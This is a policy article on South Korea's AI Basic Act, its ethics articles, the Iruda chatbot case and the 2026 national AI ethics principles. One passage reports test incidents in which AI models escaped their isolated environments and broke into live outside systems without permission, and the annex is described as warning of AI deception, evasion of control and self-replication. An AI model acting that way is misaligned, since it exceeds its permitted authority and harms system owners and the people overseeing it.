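# AI ethics principles and private ethics committees under South Korea's AI Basic Act

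## The voluntary ethics standards of 2020 and what led to them

South Korea's AI Basic Act (the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust) is the country's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 22 January 2026. Article 27 provides for national AI ethics principles, and Article 28 lets companies and institutions set up their own AI ethics committees. Both provisions continue the government's use of voluntary ethics texts, which began well before it had an AI law.

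The Ministry of Science and ICT ("the ministry") administers the Act. It prepared the 2020 ethics standards, and later the principles of August 2026, with the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a state policy institute. The 2020 standards are a soft norm, a published standard that the government asks people to follow but that carries no legal penalty, such as a fine. A company that ignores a soft norm may still lose customers, and legislators may later turn the norm into law.

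### Guidelines before 2020

The government drafted a Robot Ethics Charter in 2007 but never adopted it. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024), a history of AI governance in Korea, dates the first official AI ethics principles to 2018. That year, the ministry, the Information Culture Forum and the National Information Society Agency released ethics guidelines and a charter for the "intelligent information society", the policy term at the time. The guidelines' four principles were publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency (PACT).

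Most ethics codes of the time were written mainly for developers, which Kim (2019), in *Seoul PACT*, thought too narrow. Kim's version of the scheme has three basic roles (developer, supplier and user) and 38 guidelines that apply the four principles to them. An organisation with more than one role combines the guidelines for each, and Kim worked out a full set for the Korean government as a provider of online services. The Framework Act on Intelligent Informatisation also includes the four principles.

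On 11 November 2019 the Korea Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, also published seven principles with KISDI: human-centred service, transparency and explainability, responsibility, safety, non-discrimination, participation, and privacy with data governance. An international software trade association had sent KISDI its comments on the draft in July (BSA, 2019). Under the final transparency principle, a provider whose service seriously affects users should prepare information that they can understand, as long as this does not infringe the provider's legitimate interests. The law firm Shin & Kim (2019) told its clients that later regulation would probably start from these principles.

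The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, issued a recommendation on AI in May 2019. Its five principles cover inclusive and sustainable growth, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, security and safety, and accountability. Korea chaired the group of more than fifty experts who drafted them. The recommendation gave Korean officials a list of principles that other governments had already accepted and a model for a text that relied on voluntary compliance. Park and colleagues argue that because international texts of this kind lacked enforcement, Korea was under less pressure to change a policy that put promoting AI first.

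### The standards of December 2020

The government's national AI strategy of December 2019 made ethics standards one of its tasks. According to the ministry's press release (2020), which includes the full text of the standards, a research group of AI ethics experts began reviewing Korean and foreign principles in April 2020 and wrote a draft. The ministry consulted academics, companies and civic groups on it for three months. The ministry and KISDI published the draft on 27 November. They held a public hearing on 7 December and, as Jo reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT Unveils 'Human-Centered' National AI Ethics Guidelines*, took comments from citizens by email until 15 December. On 23 December they presented the final text to the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and the ministries issued it jointly. The public phase lasted less than four weeks, which is short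 for a text meant for the whole of society.

The highest value in the standards is "humanity". By this the ministries meant that AI should be useful to people and should also preserve and cultivate human character, without harm to mind or body. Three principles follow from it:

- **Human dignity.** A human being has a worth that no machine can replace, so people may develop and use AI only in ways that do not harm life or mental and physical health.
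- **The common good of society.** Society seeks the well-being of as many people as possible, and AI should be accessible to the vulnerable groups that an information society tends to leave out.
- **Fitness of technology for its purpose.** AI is a tool for human life. Its development and use should keep to that purpose, and the process should be ethical too.

The third principle seems to have changed after the hearing. In the draft, as Shin & Kim (2020) summarised it, the purpose of the technology depended on the aims and intentions of its user, while the final text refers to human life in general. The ministries also included a call to encourage and promote AI development under this principle, which is unusual among ethical duties.

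Ten requirements turn the principles into something closer to instructions:

1. Human rights: respect the rights that all people hold equally, and infringe no one's freedom.
2. Privacy: protect it at every stage, and keep misuse of personal information to a minimum.
3. Diversity: reflect the variety of users, reduce bias and discrimination, and spread the benefits of AI widely.
4. Prohibition of harm: never use AI to injure people, directly or indirectly, and prepare for its bad effects.
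5. Publicness: use AI for the common interest as well as for personal happiness.
6. Solidarity: maintain ties between social groups, and consider future generations.
7. Data management: use data only for its proper purpose, and control its quality to limit bias.
8. Accountability: settle who is responsible, and make the division clear between developers, service providers and users.
9. Safety: prevent risks, and give users a means of control when a system plainly errs or does harm.
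10. Transparency: explain as much as the situation allows, and tell people beforehand that a product uses AI and what risks it brings.

The ministries addressed the standards to every member of society, including government, public bodies, companies and users. They called them a moral and self-regulatory norm, as opposed to binding law, and one of their aims was to avoid holding back research or putting unfair burdens on firms that seek legitimate profit. Seven of the ten requirements contain at least one clause under which people need only "strive" for a result; the exceptions are human rights, publicness and data management. The ministries did not rank the principles. They expected conflicts between them and left these to case-by-case discussion among the people affected.

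It would be hard to establish a breach of the 2020 standards, even if someone had the job of doing so. The law firm Shin & Kim acknowledged that compliance was voluntary but still advised AI businesses to treat the principles as mandatory and start preparing checklists.

### The Iruda affair

The first public test of the standards came within weeks. In December 2020 the start-up Scatter Lab had launched Iruda (also Lee Luda), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in under a month, according to *South Korea*, an account of the case by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. In early January users complained of racist, homophobic and ableist replies, and the company suspended the service about a month after launch.

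South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission opened an investigation on 12 January 2021. It found that Scatter Lab had trained the chatbot on around 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people, collected through two older apps, without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. The chatbot drew its replies from a further 100 million messages from women in their twenties. The company argued that users had consented because the terms they saw when logging into the older apps mentioned "New Service Development", but the commission held that nobody could have foreseen a chatbot from those words. On 28 April it fined the company 103.3 million won, about 92,900 US dollars, for eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act.

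The ten requirements overlap with these findings on privacy, data management and diversity. However, the commission could enforce only the privacy statute, so it punished the handling of data but not the insulting replies that had started the scandal. Compensation came through the courts and took much longer. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* records that a Seoul court awarded plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each on 12 June 2025, and that the company appealed.

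Scatter Lab had gathered most of its data before the standards existed, so the Iruda case is poor evidence of whether they could prevent harm. It is more useful as evidence that the standards could do very little once harm had happened.

On 13 January, four civic groups, including Lawyers for a Democratic Society and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, demanded an investigation and clear legal rules. "Ethical compliance should not rely on goodwill", they wrote in a statement quoted in Choi's *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation*. On 3 February, an association of civic groups petitioned the National Human Rights Commission over the chatbot's language about women and minorities and again asked for changes to the law, according to Daum News' *Civic groups file petition over human rights violations by chatbot Luda*.

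The ministry saw the affair differently. It held a policy seminar with KISDI on 2 February. Koo's *"Seeking Human-Centered AI" Ministry of Science and ICT Holds AI Ethics Policy Seminar* quotes the seminar's stated purpose as finding a balanced policy so that ethics issues "do not hinder the development of AI technology and industry". The proposed remedies were checklists, ethics education and investment in technology.

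### The 2021 strategy, checklists and sector guides

The government turned those remedies into a programme on 13 May 2021, when it published the joint ministries' *Strategy for Realising Trustworthy AI* (2021). The strategy cites Iruda as a leading example of what can go wrong. The ministries conceded that awareness of AI ethics was low and practical measures were lacking. They noted that Korea ranked 7th of 194 countries for its government's general readiness for AI, but 21st of 34 for responsible use. They also doubted that small companies had the staff and money to write ethical principles and keep to them.

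For developers, the plan had three steps. A guidebook would turn principles such as the OECD's into technical requirements, a verification procedure would test products against the guidebook, and products that passed would receive a certificate. Industry associations would run the certification. Companies could choose whether to apply, and the ministries considered preference in public procurement as a reward. The ministries also left open the possibility of a government certificate for fields such as medicine and transport. Their worked example put chatbots in the low-risk group. A chatbot would face only one of the five safety checks that applied to a self-driving car, the exclusion of abnormal data from training. The example came four months after Iruda, though it covered only safety, not bias or privacy.

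The tool that came most directly from the 2020 standards was the self-checklist, a list of questions an organisation uses to check its own conduct. The ministries scheduled one for researchers and developers in 2021 and others for providers and users in 2022, with support from KISDI. Their sample questions turn broad requirements into practical ones. Under accountability and transparency, a developer would ask whether it had set up a way to trace the development process for an audit, for instance by recording where training data came from. Under diversity and publicness, it would ask whether it had considered differences in users' preferences and abilities. These questions are useful to an engineer who wants to do well, but the developer answers them itself, and the plan did not require anyone else to see the answers.

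In the strategy, the ministries did propose requiring companies to tell users when a service relied on high-risk AI. They put off for medium- and long-term review the rights that would let users act on that notice by refusing the service, demanding an explanation or objecting.

By 2023 the ministry and the Telecommunications Technology Association had also begun to issue guidebooks for developers in individual industries. In September of that year, the Korea Internet Self-governance Organization announced what it called the first chatbot ethics guideline from a private body (KISO, 2023). Its members, who include the internet companies Naver and Kakao as well as Scatter Lab, apply the guideline voluntarily and may base their own policies on it.

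### The limits of a standard without enforcement

Park and colleagues find the content of the 2020 standards fairly conventional, since it followed guidance from around the world. In their view, the Korean text differed in its open commitment to industrial growth and self-regulation, an approach they describe as "promote-first, regulate-later". They say the government did influence companies, through incentives, administrative guidance and direct talks, and they see evidence of this in the resemblance between company guidelines and official ones.

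That resemblance is weaker evidence of the standards' influence than it looks, because companies and ministries were drawing on the same international models, and Kakao had published an algorithm ethics charter in January 2018, almost three years before the standards. We also can't infer much about conduct from similar wording. The clearest change of behaviour in these years was at Scatter Lab. After a public scandal and a fine, it adopted ethics principles and a policy on abusive conversations in 2022, and relaunched Iruda that October with a new model. It is difficult to say how much the voluntary standards added to the pressure from the scandal and the fine.

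Non-binding guidelines also multiplied. In May 2026, when the ministry and KISDI released a draft successor to the 2020 standards, Digital Today reported concerns that it had become unclear how the guidelines of different ministries, agencies and sectors related to one another. Companies that wanted to comply could be unsure which guidelines to follow.

Meanwhile, the debate had moved to the National Assembly. Under one 2021 bill, developers only had to "endeavour" to make AI trustworthy and faced no sanctions if they did not. Another bill that year placed specific duties on operators of high-risk AI. A 2023 bill that merged several proposals stalled after industry objected to the high-risk duties and civic groups objected to the principle of permitting AI first and regulating it afterwards. The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. The Act consolidated 19 bills, according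 to the OECD's policy navigator, and retained a role for voluntary ethics.

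## What the AI Basic Act says about ethics principles and ethics committees

Of the 19 bills behind the AI Basic Act, members of the ruling party proposed five, the opposition twelve, and members of both sides two, by Shin & Kim's count. The National Assembly's science committee merged the bills and unanimously approved the result on 26 November 2024, and the judiciary committee approved it on 17 December, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Between the two votes, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and the Assembly impeached him. The bill still passed on 26 December with overwhelming support from both sides, according to law professor Kyoungjin Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

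The Assembly has amended the Act since then, mostly to promote the industry. The Ministry of Science and ICT's index of the amended Act (2026) includes new articles on research institutes and on help with the cost of AI services. Further changes took effect on 21 July 2026. Edaily reported that they require public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, and the state to support people at a disadvantage in using AI. In October the Cabinet approved another amendment that will have the ministry make publicly funded training data available through a central platform. Articles 27 and 28 have kept their numbers and subjects throughout. Members of the Assembly filed nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, and none of those An Se-jun describes in *From High-Risk AI Management to Looser Output Labelling* (2026) concerns ethics principles or committees. More amendments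 are likely, because the National AI Strategy Committee decided on 6 November that the government should revise existing laws before writing new ones (Kim Dong-won, *AI Legislation to Put Amending Existing Laws First*, 2026).

### Who and what the Act covers

Article 2 defines AI ethics as the standards that all members of society should observe when they develop, provide or use AI. The ethics articles therefore address everyone, as the 2020 standards did. Most of the binding duties fall on AI business operators, which can be companies, other organisations, individuals or state bodies. The Act distinguishes operators that develop AI and provide it to others from those that use a developer's AI to offer their own products or services, such as a start-up that builds a chatbot on another firm's language model. The Act also applies to foreign operators whose activities affect the Korean market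 or Korean users, according to FPF's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*.

The Act also defines a "user" as someone who receives an AI product or service, and an "affected person" as someone whose life, physical safety or basic rights the product or service significantly affects, whether or not they are a customer.

The strictest duties apply to high-impact AI. A system belongs to this category if it can significantly affect human life, safety or basic rights and also operates in one of the fields on a list. In the translation by CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a Georgetown University research centre, the fields are:

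- energy supply and the production of drinking water;
- health-care systems and medical devices;
- nuclear materials and facilities;
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests;
- judgements with a significant effect on a person's rights and duties, such as those on jobs and loans;
- transport;
- public bodies' decisions that affect citizens, such as whether someone qualifies for a service;
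- the assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school;
- other fields that the government adds by decree.

A companion chatbot like Iruda does not obviously fit any of these fields. It would still count as generative AI under the present Act, so the duties to inform users would apply, but the extra safeguards for high-impact systems would not.

### Article 27: the ethics principles

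A summary on the website of Vietnam's justice ministry, Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal's *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), goes through both ethics articles paragraph by paragraph, as the Assembly first enacted them. Under the first paragraph of Article 27 the government "may" issue and announce ethics principles. It has no duty to do so. If it does, the principles must include three subjects:

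1. safety and reliability, so that developing and using AI does not harm people's lives, bodies or mental health;
2. accessibility, so that everyone can use AI products and services freely and conveniently;
3. the development and use of AI in ways that contribute to human well-being and prosperity.

This list is a rather thin minimum. A government could satisfy Article 27 without covering privacy, discrimination, transparency or accountability, which all appeared in the 2020 standards, though it could also add them. The joint ministries first used the Article 27 power in August 2026, and their principles include privacy, according to The Korea Times article *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026).

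The second paragraph contains the article's only duty, which falls on the Minister of Science and ICT. The minister must gather opinions from different parts of society and draw up a plan so that everyone involved in developing and using AI can put the principles into practice. The minister must also publish the plan, promote it and provide education on it. The paragraph sets no deadline, does not specify what the plan should contain, and does not require anyone to follow it.

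Under the third paragraph, when the head of a central government agency or a local government writes or revises an AI ethics standard, the minister may give an opinion or recommendation on whether it is consistent with the national principles and the implementation plan. "Standard" here includes laws and regulations as well as guidelines. This power could reduce the overlap between ministries' guidelines that Digital Today reported in May 2026. However, this article of the Act does not require the other authority to consult the minister first or to change its text afterwards.

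Article 8 provides a stronger mechanism through the National AI Strategy Committee, which the president chairs. When the committee recommends a change to a law or system, the responsible agency must prepare a plan to carry it out, according to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a study by ITIF, an American technology policy think tank. The committee can also send recommendations on AI ethics directly to AI business operators, but companies don't have to follow them.

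### Article 28: the private ethics committees

Article 28 is also permissive. Three groups may set up a private ethics committee to help them comply with the principles: educational and research institutions whose staff research or develop AI, AI business operators, and other AI-related institutions that the government names by decree. Since the definition of an operator includes state bodies, a public agency that offers an AI service seems to qualify, even though the committees are called "private".

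The committee's Korean name contains the word *jayul*, which means autonomous or self-regulating. Official English versions of the title use either "private autonomous" or "private-sector self-regulatory", while the Vietnamese summary uses "independent". "Independent" could mislead, because the committee is autonomous in the sense that the state does not run it, but it is still part of the organisation whose work it reviews.

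The second paragraph gives the committee six tasks, which it carries out on its own initiative:

1. check whether the organisation follows the ethics principles when it researches, develops and uses AI;
2. investigate and study safety problems and human rights violations connected with the technology;
3. inspect and supervise the process and results of research, development and use;
4. teach the principles to the organisation's researchers and other staff;
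5. write ethics guidelines suited to particular fields;
6. do whatever else is necessary to put the principles into effect.

Taken literally, this wide remit would let a committee follow a medical AI system from the choice of training data to its use in a hospital, and look into a patient's complaint. But Article 28 gives the committee no power to insist on any of this. The committee has no right under the article to see documents or delay a product, and the organisation has no duty to publish the committee's findings or respond to them.

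The third paragraph lets the organisation decide how the committee is formed and run, subject to three conditions on membership. The members cannot all be of one gender, and they must include people with the knowledge and experience to judge social and ethical questions and people from outside the organisation. The article does not specify how many outsiders there should be or who should choose them, so a committee of nine executives and one outside professor could probably meet the conditions if both genders were represented and someone on it had the necessary expertise.

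The fourth paragraph allows the minister to write and distribute model guidelines to help committees form and operate fairly and impartially. The guidelines could fill many of the gaps, for instance by suggesting a share of outside members or a procedure for conflicts of interest. The minister does not have to write them, and Article 28 does not require an organisation to adopt them.

Companies did not need permission to set up ethics committees before the article. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* says the article creates a legal basis for such committees. In practice, it gives them an official name, a list of tasks and rules on membership. These rules have some value for outsiders, who can now ask a company whether its committee meets the statutory description. However, a company can avoid this question by giving its committee another name or by not having one.

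### The Enforcement Decree

Korean framework laws often leave details to a presidential decree. Shin & Kim note that the Enforcement Decree of the AI Basic Act took effect on the same day as the Act. Article 28 leaves it to the decree to name further types of institution that may set up ethics committees, but the Act itself sets out the committees' tasks and membership conditions.

The drafting of the decree focused on the binding duties. ITIF reviewed the September 2025 draft and reported proposals under each of Articles 31 to 36, but none under Articles 27 or 28. The ministry revised the draft and took public comments on it from 12 November to 22 December, so ITIF's account may not fully match the final text.

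### The binding duties

ITIF divides this chapter of the Act into soft law (Articles 27 to 30) and hard law (Articles 31 to 36). The division is useful, although one of the provisions ITIF classifies as hard law is actually soft law.

Article 31, on transparency, requires operators to tell users in advance that a product or service relies on high-impact or generative AI. They must label the output of generative AI, and must clearly disclose artificial sound, images or video that is hard to tell from reality. For works of art, they may make this disclosure in a way that does not spoil the display or enjoyment of the work.

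**Safety (Article 32).** This article covers systems trained with more computation than a threshold in the decree, which the September draft put at 10²⁶ calculations. Operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the minister. Because the threshold is based on training computation, a small model that screens job applicants falls outside Article 32 even if it does serious damage.

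**High-impact AI (Articles 33 and 34).** Operators first assess for themselves whether a system is high-impact, and can ask the minister to confirm the answer. The September draft gave the minister 30 days to reply, with an extension for complex cases. If the system is high-impact, Article 34 requires:

- a risk management plan;
- a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, as far as this is technically possible;
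- measures to protect users;
- human supervision;
- documents that show what the operator has done.

Under the September draft, operators would also have to publish the main points of their risk management and user protection, excluding trade secrets, and keep the documents for five years. These duties are much closer to external accountability than anything in Article 28, because they create a record that officials can later demand.

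**Impact assessment (Article 35).** According to Chambers, a legal publisher, operators "must make efforts" to assess how high-impact AI affects basic rights before they offer the product or service. This wording is weaker than ITIF's description of the assessment as a requirement. The Act also gives operators a commercial incentive, because public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed. The September draft allowed operators to do the assessment in-house, so a company could presumably give the job to its voluntary private ethics committee, which could then help it win public contracts.

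Article 36 requires foreign operators above certain thresholds, such as revenue or number of users, to appoint a domestic representative in Korea.

Under the Act's basic principles, affected persons should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind an AI system's final result, within technical and reasonable limits. The ministries had put off a right to explanation in their 2021 strategy. Article 34 requires operators of high-impact AI to plan for such explanations.

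ITIF would replace much of this and have regulators measure how systems perform after release. It considers the voluntary measures the more promising part of the chapter and fears that Articles 33 to 35 will produce paperwork without making systems safer. The worry about paperwork is reasonable, but it applies at least as much to an ethics committee that checks its own organisation's compliance, and no regulator reads that committee's paperwork.

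### Investigations and fines

Under Article 40, the minister may investigate an operator after finding or suspecting a violation, or after receiving a complaint about one. The minister may demand documents and send officials to the operator's premises to inspect its records. If the investigation confirms a violation, the minister may order the operator to stop or correct it.

Article 43 sets a maximum administrative fine of 30 million won, less than a third of what Scatter Lab paid in 2021 under the privacy statute. The Vietnamese summary lists three grounds for a fine: failing to notify users, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. The law firm Cooley (2026) also lists refusing a government inspection. Several of the binding duties therefore carry no immediate fine. For example, a company operating high-impact AI without a risk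 management plan would first receive an order, and would be fined only if it disobeyed.

| Provision | Type of rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics principles (Art. 27) | Optional for the government; the minister must plan and promote | None |
| Private ethics committees (Art. 28) | Optional, with conditions on membership | None |
| Telling users about AI (Art. 31) | Binding | Fine of up to 30 million won |
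| Labelling AI output (Art. 31) | Binding | Fine only after a breached order |
| Safety of large systems (Art. 32) | Binding | Fine only after a breached order |
| Safeguards for high-impact AI (Art. 34) | Binding | Fine only after a breached order |
| Impact assessment (Art. 35) | Duty to make efforts | None |
| Domestic representative (Art. 36) | Binding | Fine of up to 30 million won |

The Act's only criminal penalty, in Article 42, is for people who leak or misuse secrets they learned while carrying out duties under the Act. They face up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won.

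The difference between the two halves of the chapter matters in practice to people harmed by AI systems. The ministry has grounds to investigate a complaint that a company hid its use of generative AI, but disregarding the national ethics principles or never setting up a committee does not violate the Act. If a company's committee had no outside members, it would fail the conditions in Article 28, but the company would still not face a fine under Article 43.

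The ministry has not yet fined anyone under the Act. When it published the revised draft decree in November 2025, it promised a grace period of at least one year before imposing fines and said it would use the time to help companies meet their obligations. The earliest possible date for a fine is therefore late January 2027.

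## The national AI ethics principles of August 2026

In August 2026, the ministries issued national AI ethics principles under Article 27 ("the 2026 principles"). The 2026 principles succeed the 2020 standards and are also voluntary, but they are much more detailed about who should do what.

### How the ministry drafted them

From December 2025 to April 2026, the ministry and KISDI reviewed Korean and foreign examples. The ministry launched a group of expert advisers on 13 March, according to MLex's *South Korea starts drafting AI ethics principles to overhaul 2020 guidelines* (2026). On 28 May the ministry and KISDI announced a first draft, and took comments through a website from 29 May to 8 July. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Draft of National AI Ethics Principles Unveiled*, the draft's three values were human dignity, the common good and "technological trustworthiness". Its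 six principles were human autonomy, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, sustainability, safety and transparency.

The first draft omitted accountability, although it had been one of the ten requirements in 2020. The ministry received 116 written comments and made accountability a separate principle in the second draft, according to Choi Hyo-kyung (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Reworks AI Ethics Principles After Six Years*. The second draft also changed sustainability from a principle to a value, and replaced technological trustworthiness with a principle of reliability and human autonomy with "human-centredness".

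The ministry and KISDI presented this version at a public debate in Seoul on 14 August. Kim Kyung-man, who heads the ministry's AI policy office, said there that the process of participation and discussion mattered more than the content. The final document is dated 21 August, only a week later, which left little time to use what people said. The science ministers' meeting approved it in writing, without a discussion in person, together with a roadmap for self-driving vehicles. ZDNet Korea, a technology news site, dates that meeting to 24 August, the day the ministry announced the principles.

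The ministry and KISDI collected 153 opinions in all, according to Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026). This is a small number, although the comment period lasted almost six weeks, longer than the entire public phase in 2020.

### Why the ministry wanted a new text

The ministry wanted to combine different agencies' scattered guidelines in one national text and to catch up with the technology. Choi Woo-seok, the head of its AI safety and trust division, said the principles assume that AI is essential infrastructure and its use is no longer optional, according to Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released*. Generative AI had become common since 2020, followed by AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and AI that controls machines. Money Today also lists newer social disputes over the surveillance of workers, job losses, copyright and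 the use of AI in hiring.

The ministry's slides, which the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR reproduced, described recent incidents at two American AI companies. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, because the model could find unknown software flaws and develop attacks on them. Between April and July, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests. Several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, found an undisclosed flaw in the test infrastructure, left their isolated environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the Anthropic cases, a configuration error led models including Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 to treat real systems as simulated targets and enter them without permission.

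The ministry's revision was under way by December 2025, so the incidents cannot have prompted it. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July and Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July, both after comments on the first draft had closed. The incidents may have influenced some of the second draft's new content, such as the reliability principle, under which AI should stay within its permitted authority.

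Choi Woo-seok also gave a practical motive, which was that the government had to ease people's worries about AI before they could use it well. In this respect the new text has the same two purposes as the old one. *Government Establishes 'AI Ethics Principles'* (Jung Hyun-jung, 2026) quotes the ministry, in one sentence, on both AI's productivity gains and the growing concern over how much judgement people should leave to it.

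### Legal status and structure

The joint ministries describe the principles as a self-regulatory norm that has no legal force and does not replace any law, but they also make them the basis for ethics standards and guidelines in every sector. A ministry that writes guidelines for AI in hospitals or schools should therefore start from the principles, and under Article 27 the science minister can comment if it does not. The principles may well affect companies mostly through more specific texts that other authorities base on them.

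At the debate, Choi Woo-seok, an official, said that no further regulation would be needed if people followed the principles properly, but Lee Ju-hee, a member of the National Assembly, said that legislation would support the principles.

The values and principles fill about four of the document's 23 pages. Most of the rest is an annex that explains each principle and assigns roles to three groups. Suppliers plan, develop, provide or run AI systems. Users receive AI products or use them in their work. "Government and society" includes the press, academics and civic groups. One organisation can belong to several groups. For instance, a firm that adds a chatbot to its own website is a user of the underlying model and a supplier to its customers.

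The ministries also define affected persons, and their definition is broader than the Act's because the effect can be indirect and need not be significant. The annex has no separate list for affected persons, although civic groups at the debate had asked the ministry to treat them as people who exercise rights.

### The values and the seven principles

Human dignity means that people are ends in themselves who make their own choices, including when they use AI. The common good means that AI should build social trust and shared benefits as well as improve individual lives. Sustainability means that future generations should share in the benefits of AI, and that its development should preserve the environment and social conditions people depend on.

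The seven principles apply these values over the whole life of an AI system, from planning to disposal:

1. **Human-centredness.** AI should support people's judgement, and they should be able to intervene in its operation when necessary. Developers and users should guard against over-reliance.
2. **Privacy protection.** No one should use AI for improper surveillance. Organisations should process personal data only for a set purpose, and help people exercise control over their own data.
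3. **Fairness and inclusiveness.** Those involved should try to prevent bias that leads to discrimination, open AI to everyone and let all stakeholders take part in discussions about it.
4. **Accountability.** Everyone should know their own role. When something goes wrong, they should establish who is responsible and see that the victims get redress. Powerful actors carry more responsibility.
5. **Safety.** AI should not harm life, health or property. Safeguards should match the level of risk, and they should also cover misuse, outside attacks and the distortion of public opinion.
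6. **Reliability.** An AI system needs a minimum standard of performance suited to its purpose. It should stay within its purpose and permitted authority, and someone should keep checking how it performs.
7. **Transparency.** People should learn that an organisation is using AI, how far it does so and what the limits are. Those involved should also try to share the criteria behind AI's judgements and the level of risk.

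The wording varies in strength. Eight of the twenty statements under these headings call only for people to "strive" for a result, including all three on fairness and inclusiveness. None of the statements on privacy or safety is qualified this way. Only the statement on minimum performance uses the Korean form for "must". These differences have no legal effect, but anyone drafting a sector guideline could reasonably read them as a sign of where the ministries were prepared to be firm.

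As in 2020, the ministries did not rank the principles and left the people involved to resolve conflicts between them. Under the annex, someone who explains an AI decision should also consider privacy, security, trade secrets and intellectual property, and government should reconcile people's data rights with research and journalism in the public interest. The annex does not settle how to weigh these interests when, for example, a company and a rejected applicant disagree about how much of a scoring system to reveal.

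### Accountability and redress in the annex

The annex has a table of roles for each of the twenty statements. By PyTorchKR's count, the tables contain 126 items: 41 for suppliers, 36 for users and 49 for government and society.

Under the principles, suppliers should settle who has authority to decide what, and record important decisions and changes. If several companies are involved, they should leave no gap between their responsibilities. Users should not shift their own responsibility onto the AI. Public bodies should not use procurement or outsourcing to pass public responsibility on to others.

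The statement on redress is the most useful to examine in detail because it concerns what happens after harm. For example, a company might reject a job applicant after a screening tool it bought misreads her application.

- The developer of the tool, as its supplier, should find the cause and who is responsible, correct the fault, and have a procedure through which the applicant can quickly ask for redress and receive it.
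- The employer, as a user, should tell those concerned about the harm and help with information for the investigation and the redress.
- Government should maintain systems that establish responsibility and provide redress in good time, and make it easy for the applicant to find out her rights and the procedures open to her.

The employer has a small part, even though it made the decision. Its items on the list do not include reconsidering the application or paying compensation. It would have to do more if it also counted as a supplier, perhaps because it runs the tool itself. The main statement on redress applies to everyone involved and does not include the word "strive", so one can argue that the employer should see to redress as well. But there is no deadline, no measure of adequate redress, and no body to decide if the developer and the employer blame each other.

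At the debate, Lee Ji-eun of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy had asked for stronger procedures, including notice to affected people and a way for them to object. The final annex covers objections under transparency. If AI contributes to a decision that seriously affects someone's rights or opportunities, suppliers should provide a way to get an explanation and the information needed to object or ask for a review. The annex does not specify who would conduct the review.

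The last part of accountability is proportionate responsibility. Suppliers with more data, staff, resources and market power should examine their effects on society more widely and take the necessary measures. The ministries extend the same idea to countries with strong AI industries. The principles set no numerical threshold for this responsibility, unlike the computation threshold in Article 32 of the Act, so each company decides for itself whether it is powerful enough for the wider responsibility to apply.

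### What changed from the 2020 standards

Like the 2020 text, the 2026 principles are voluntary, apply to all of society, and include human dignity and the common good as values. Privacy, accountability, safety and transparency are headings in both texts. The ministries dropped the two-level scheme of principles and requirements, "humanity" as the highest value, and the principle that technology should fit its purpose. They kept much of the content from the discarded headings. For example, concern for future generations moved from solidarity to sustainability, and the rule that organisations should use data only for its proper purpose moved to privacy.

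| Subject | 2020 standards | 2026 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Users of AI | Among those addressed, without a list of their own | 36 items in the annex |
| Over-reliance on AI | No provision | Part of human-centredness |
| After harm occurs | Clear division of responsibility | Clear division of responsibility and redress |
| Powerful companies and countries | No special responsibility | Responsibility in proportion to influence |
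| Loss of control | Users should be able to control a system that plainly errs | Deception, evasion of control and self-replication are possible risks |
| Promotion of AI | An explicit call to encourage development | No equivalent among the values and principles |

The ministry presented "user ethics" as a main feature of the new text. The 2020 standards already included users, so only the detail is new. The text says users should not invade other people's privacy by entering their private conversations or photographs into AI systems, and should not bypass safety features. They should mention the use of AI when they share AI-made work, where the context calls for it, and remember that AI may produce results that reflect their own preferences. Companies could use such advice to blame their customers. The ministries partly guard against this by attributing over-reliance to the design of services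 as well as to the attitude of users. They say suppliers should check whether their service encourages dependence and improve it if necessary.

The ministries' description of AI itself has changed more. In a note to the 2020 standards, the ministry said that they did not assume AI that was self-aware and could really think and act. The 2026 annex does not call AI conscious either, but it warns that more autonomous systems might deliberately deceive people, evade human control, or copy and spread themselves regardless of what people intend. Under the annex, suppliers should examine such risks to society and prepare ways to prevent, restrict or respond to them. This advice is quite general, given that the ministry had illustrated the danger with real break-ins, and the annex includes no tests or thresholds.

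The ministries involved in 2020 had also promised not to put unfair burdens on companies. In the new text, the ministries instead offer a similar assurance at the start of the annex, warning against interpreting the annex as widening the principles or adding new duties. A developer accused of ignoring one of the annex's 41 items can therefore reply that the items only help explain the principles, which are themselves voluntary.

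### Two disputes over wording

Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety at Kakao, said at the debate that companies had been waiting for a national standard, but he objected to the disclosure of training data under the transparency principle. ZDNet Korea reported that he objected because the extent of disclosure affects copyright, trade secrets and the industry's competitiveness, and because legislation was still under discussion. Money Today reported that he also feared a clause in the ethics principles could influence the debate on legislation.

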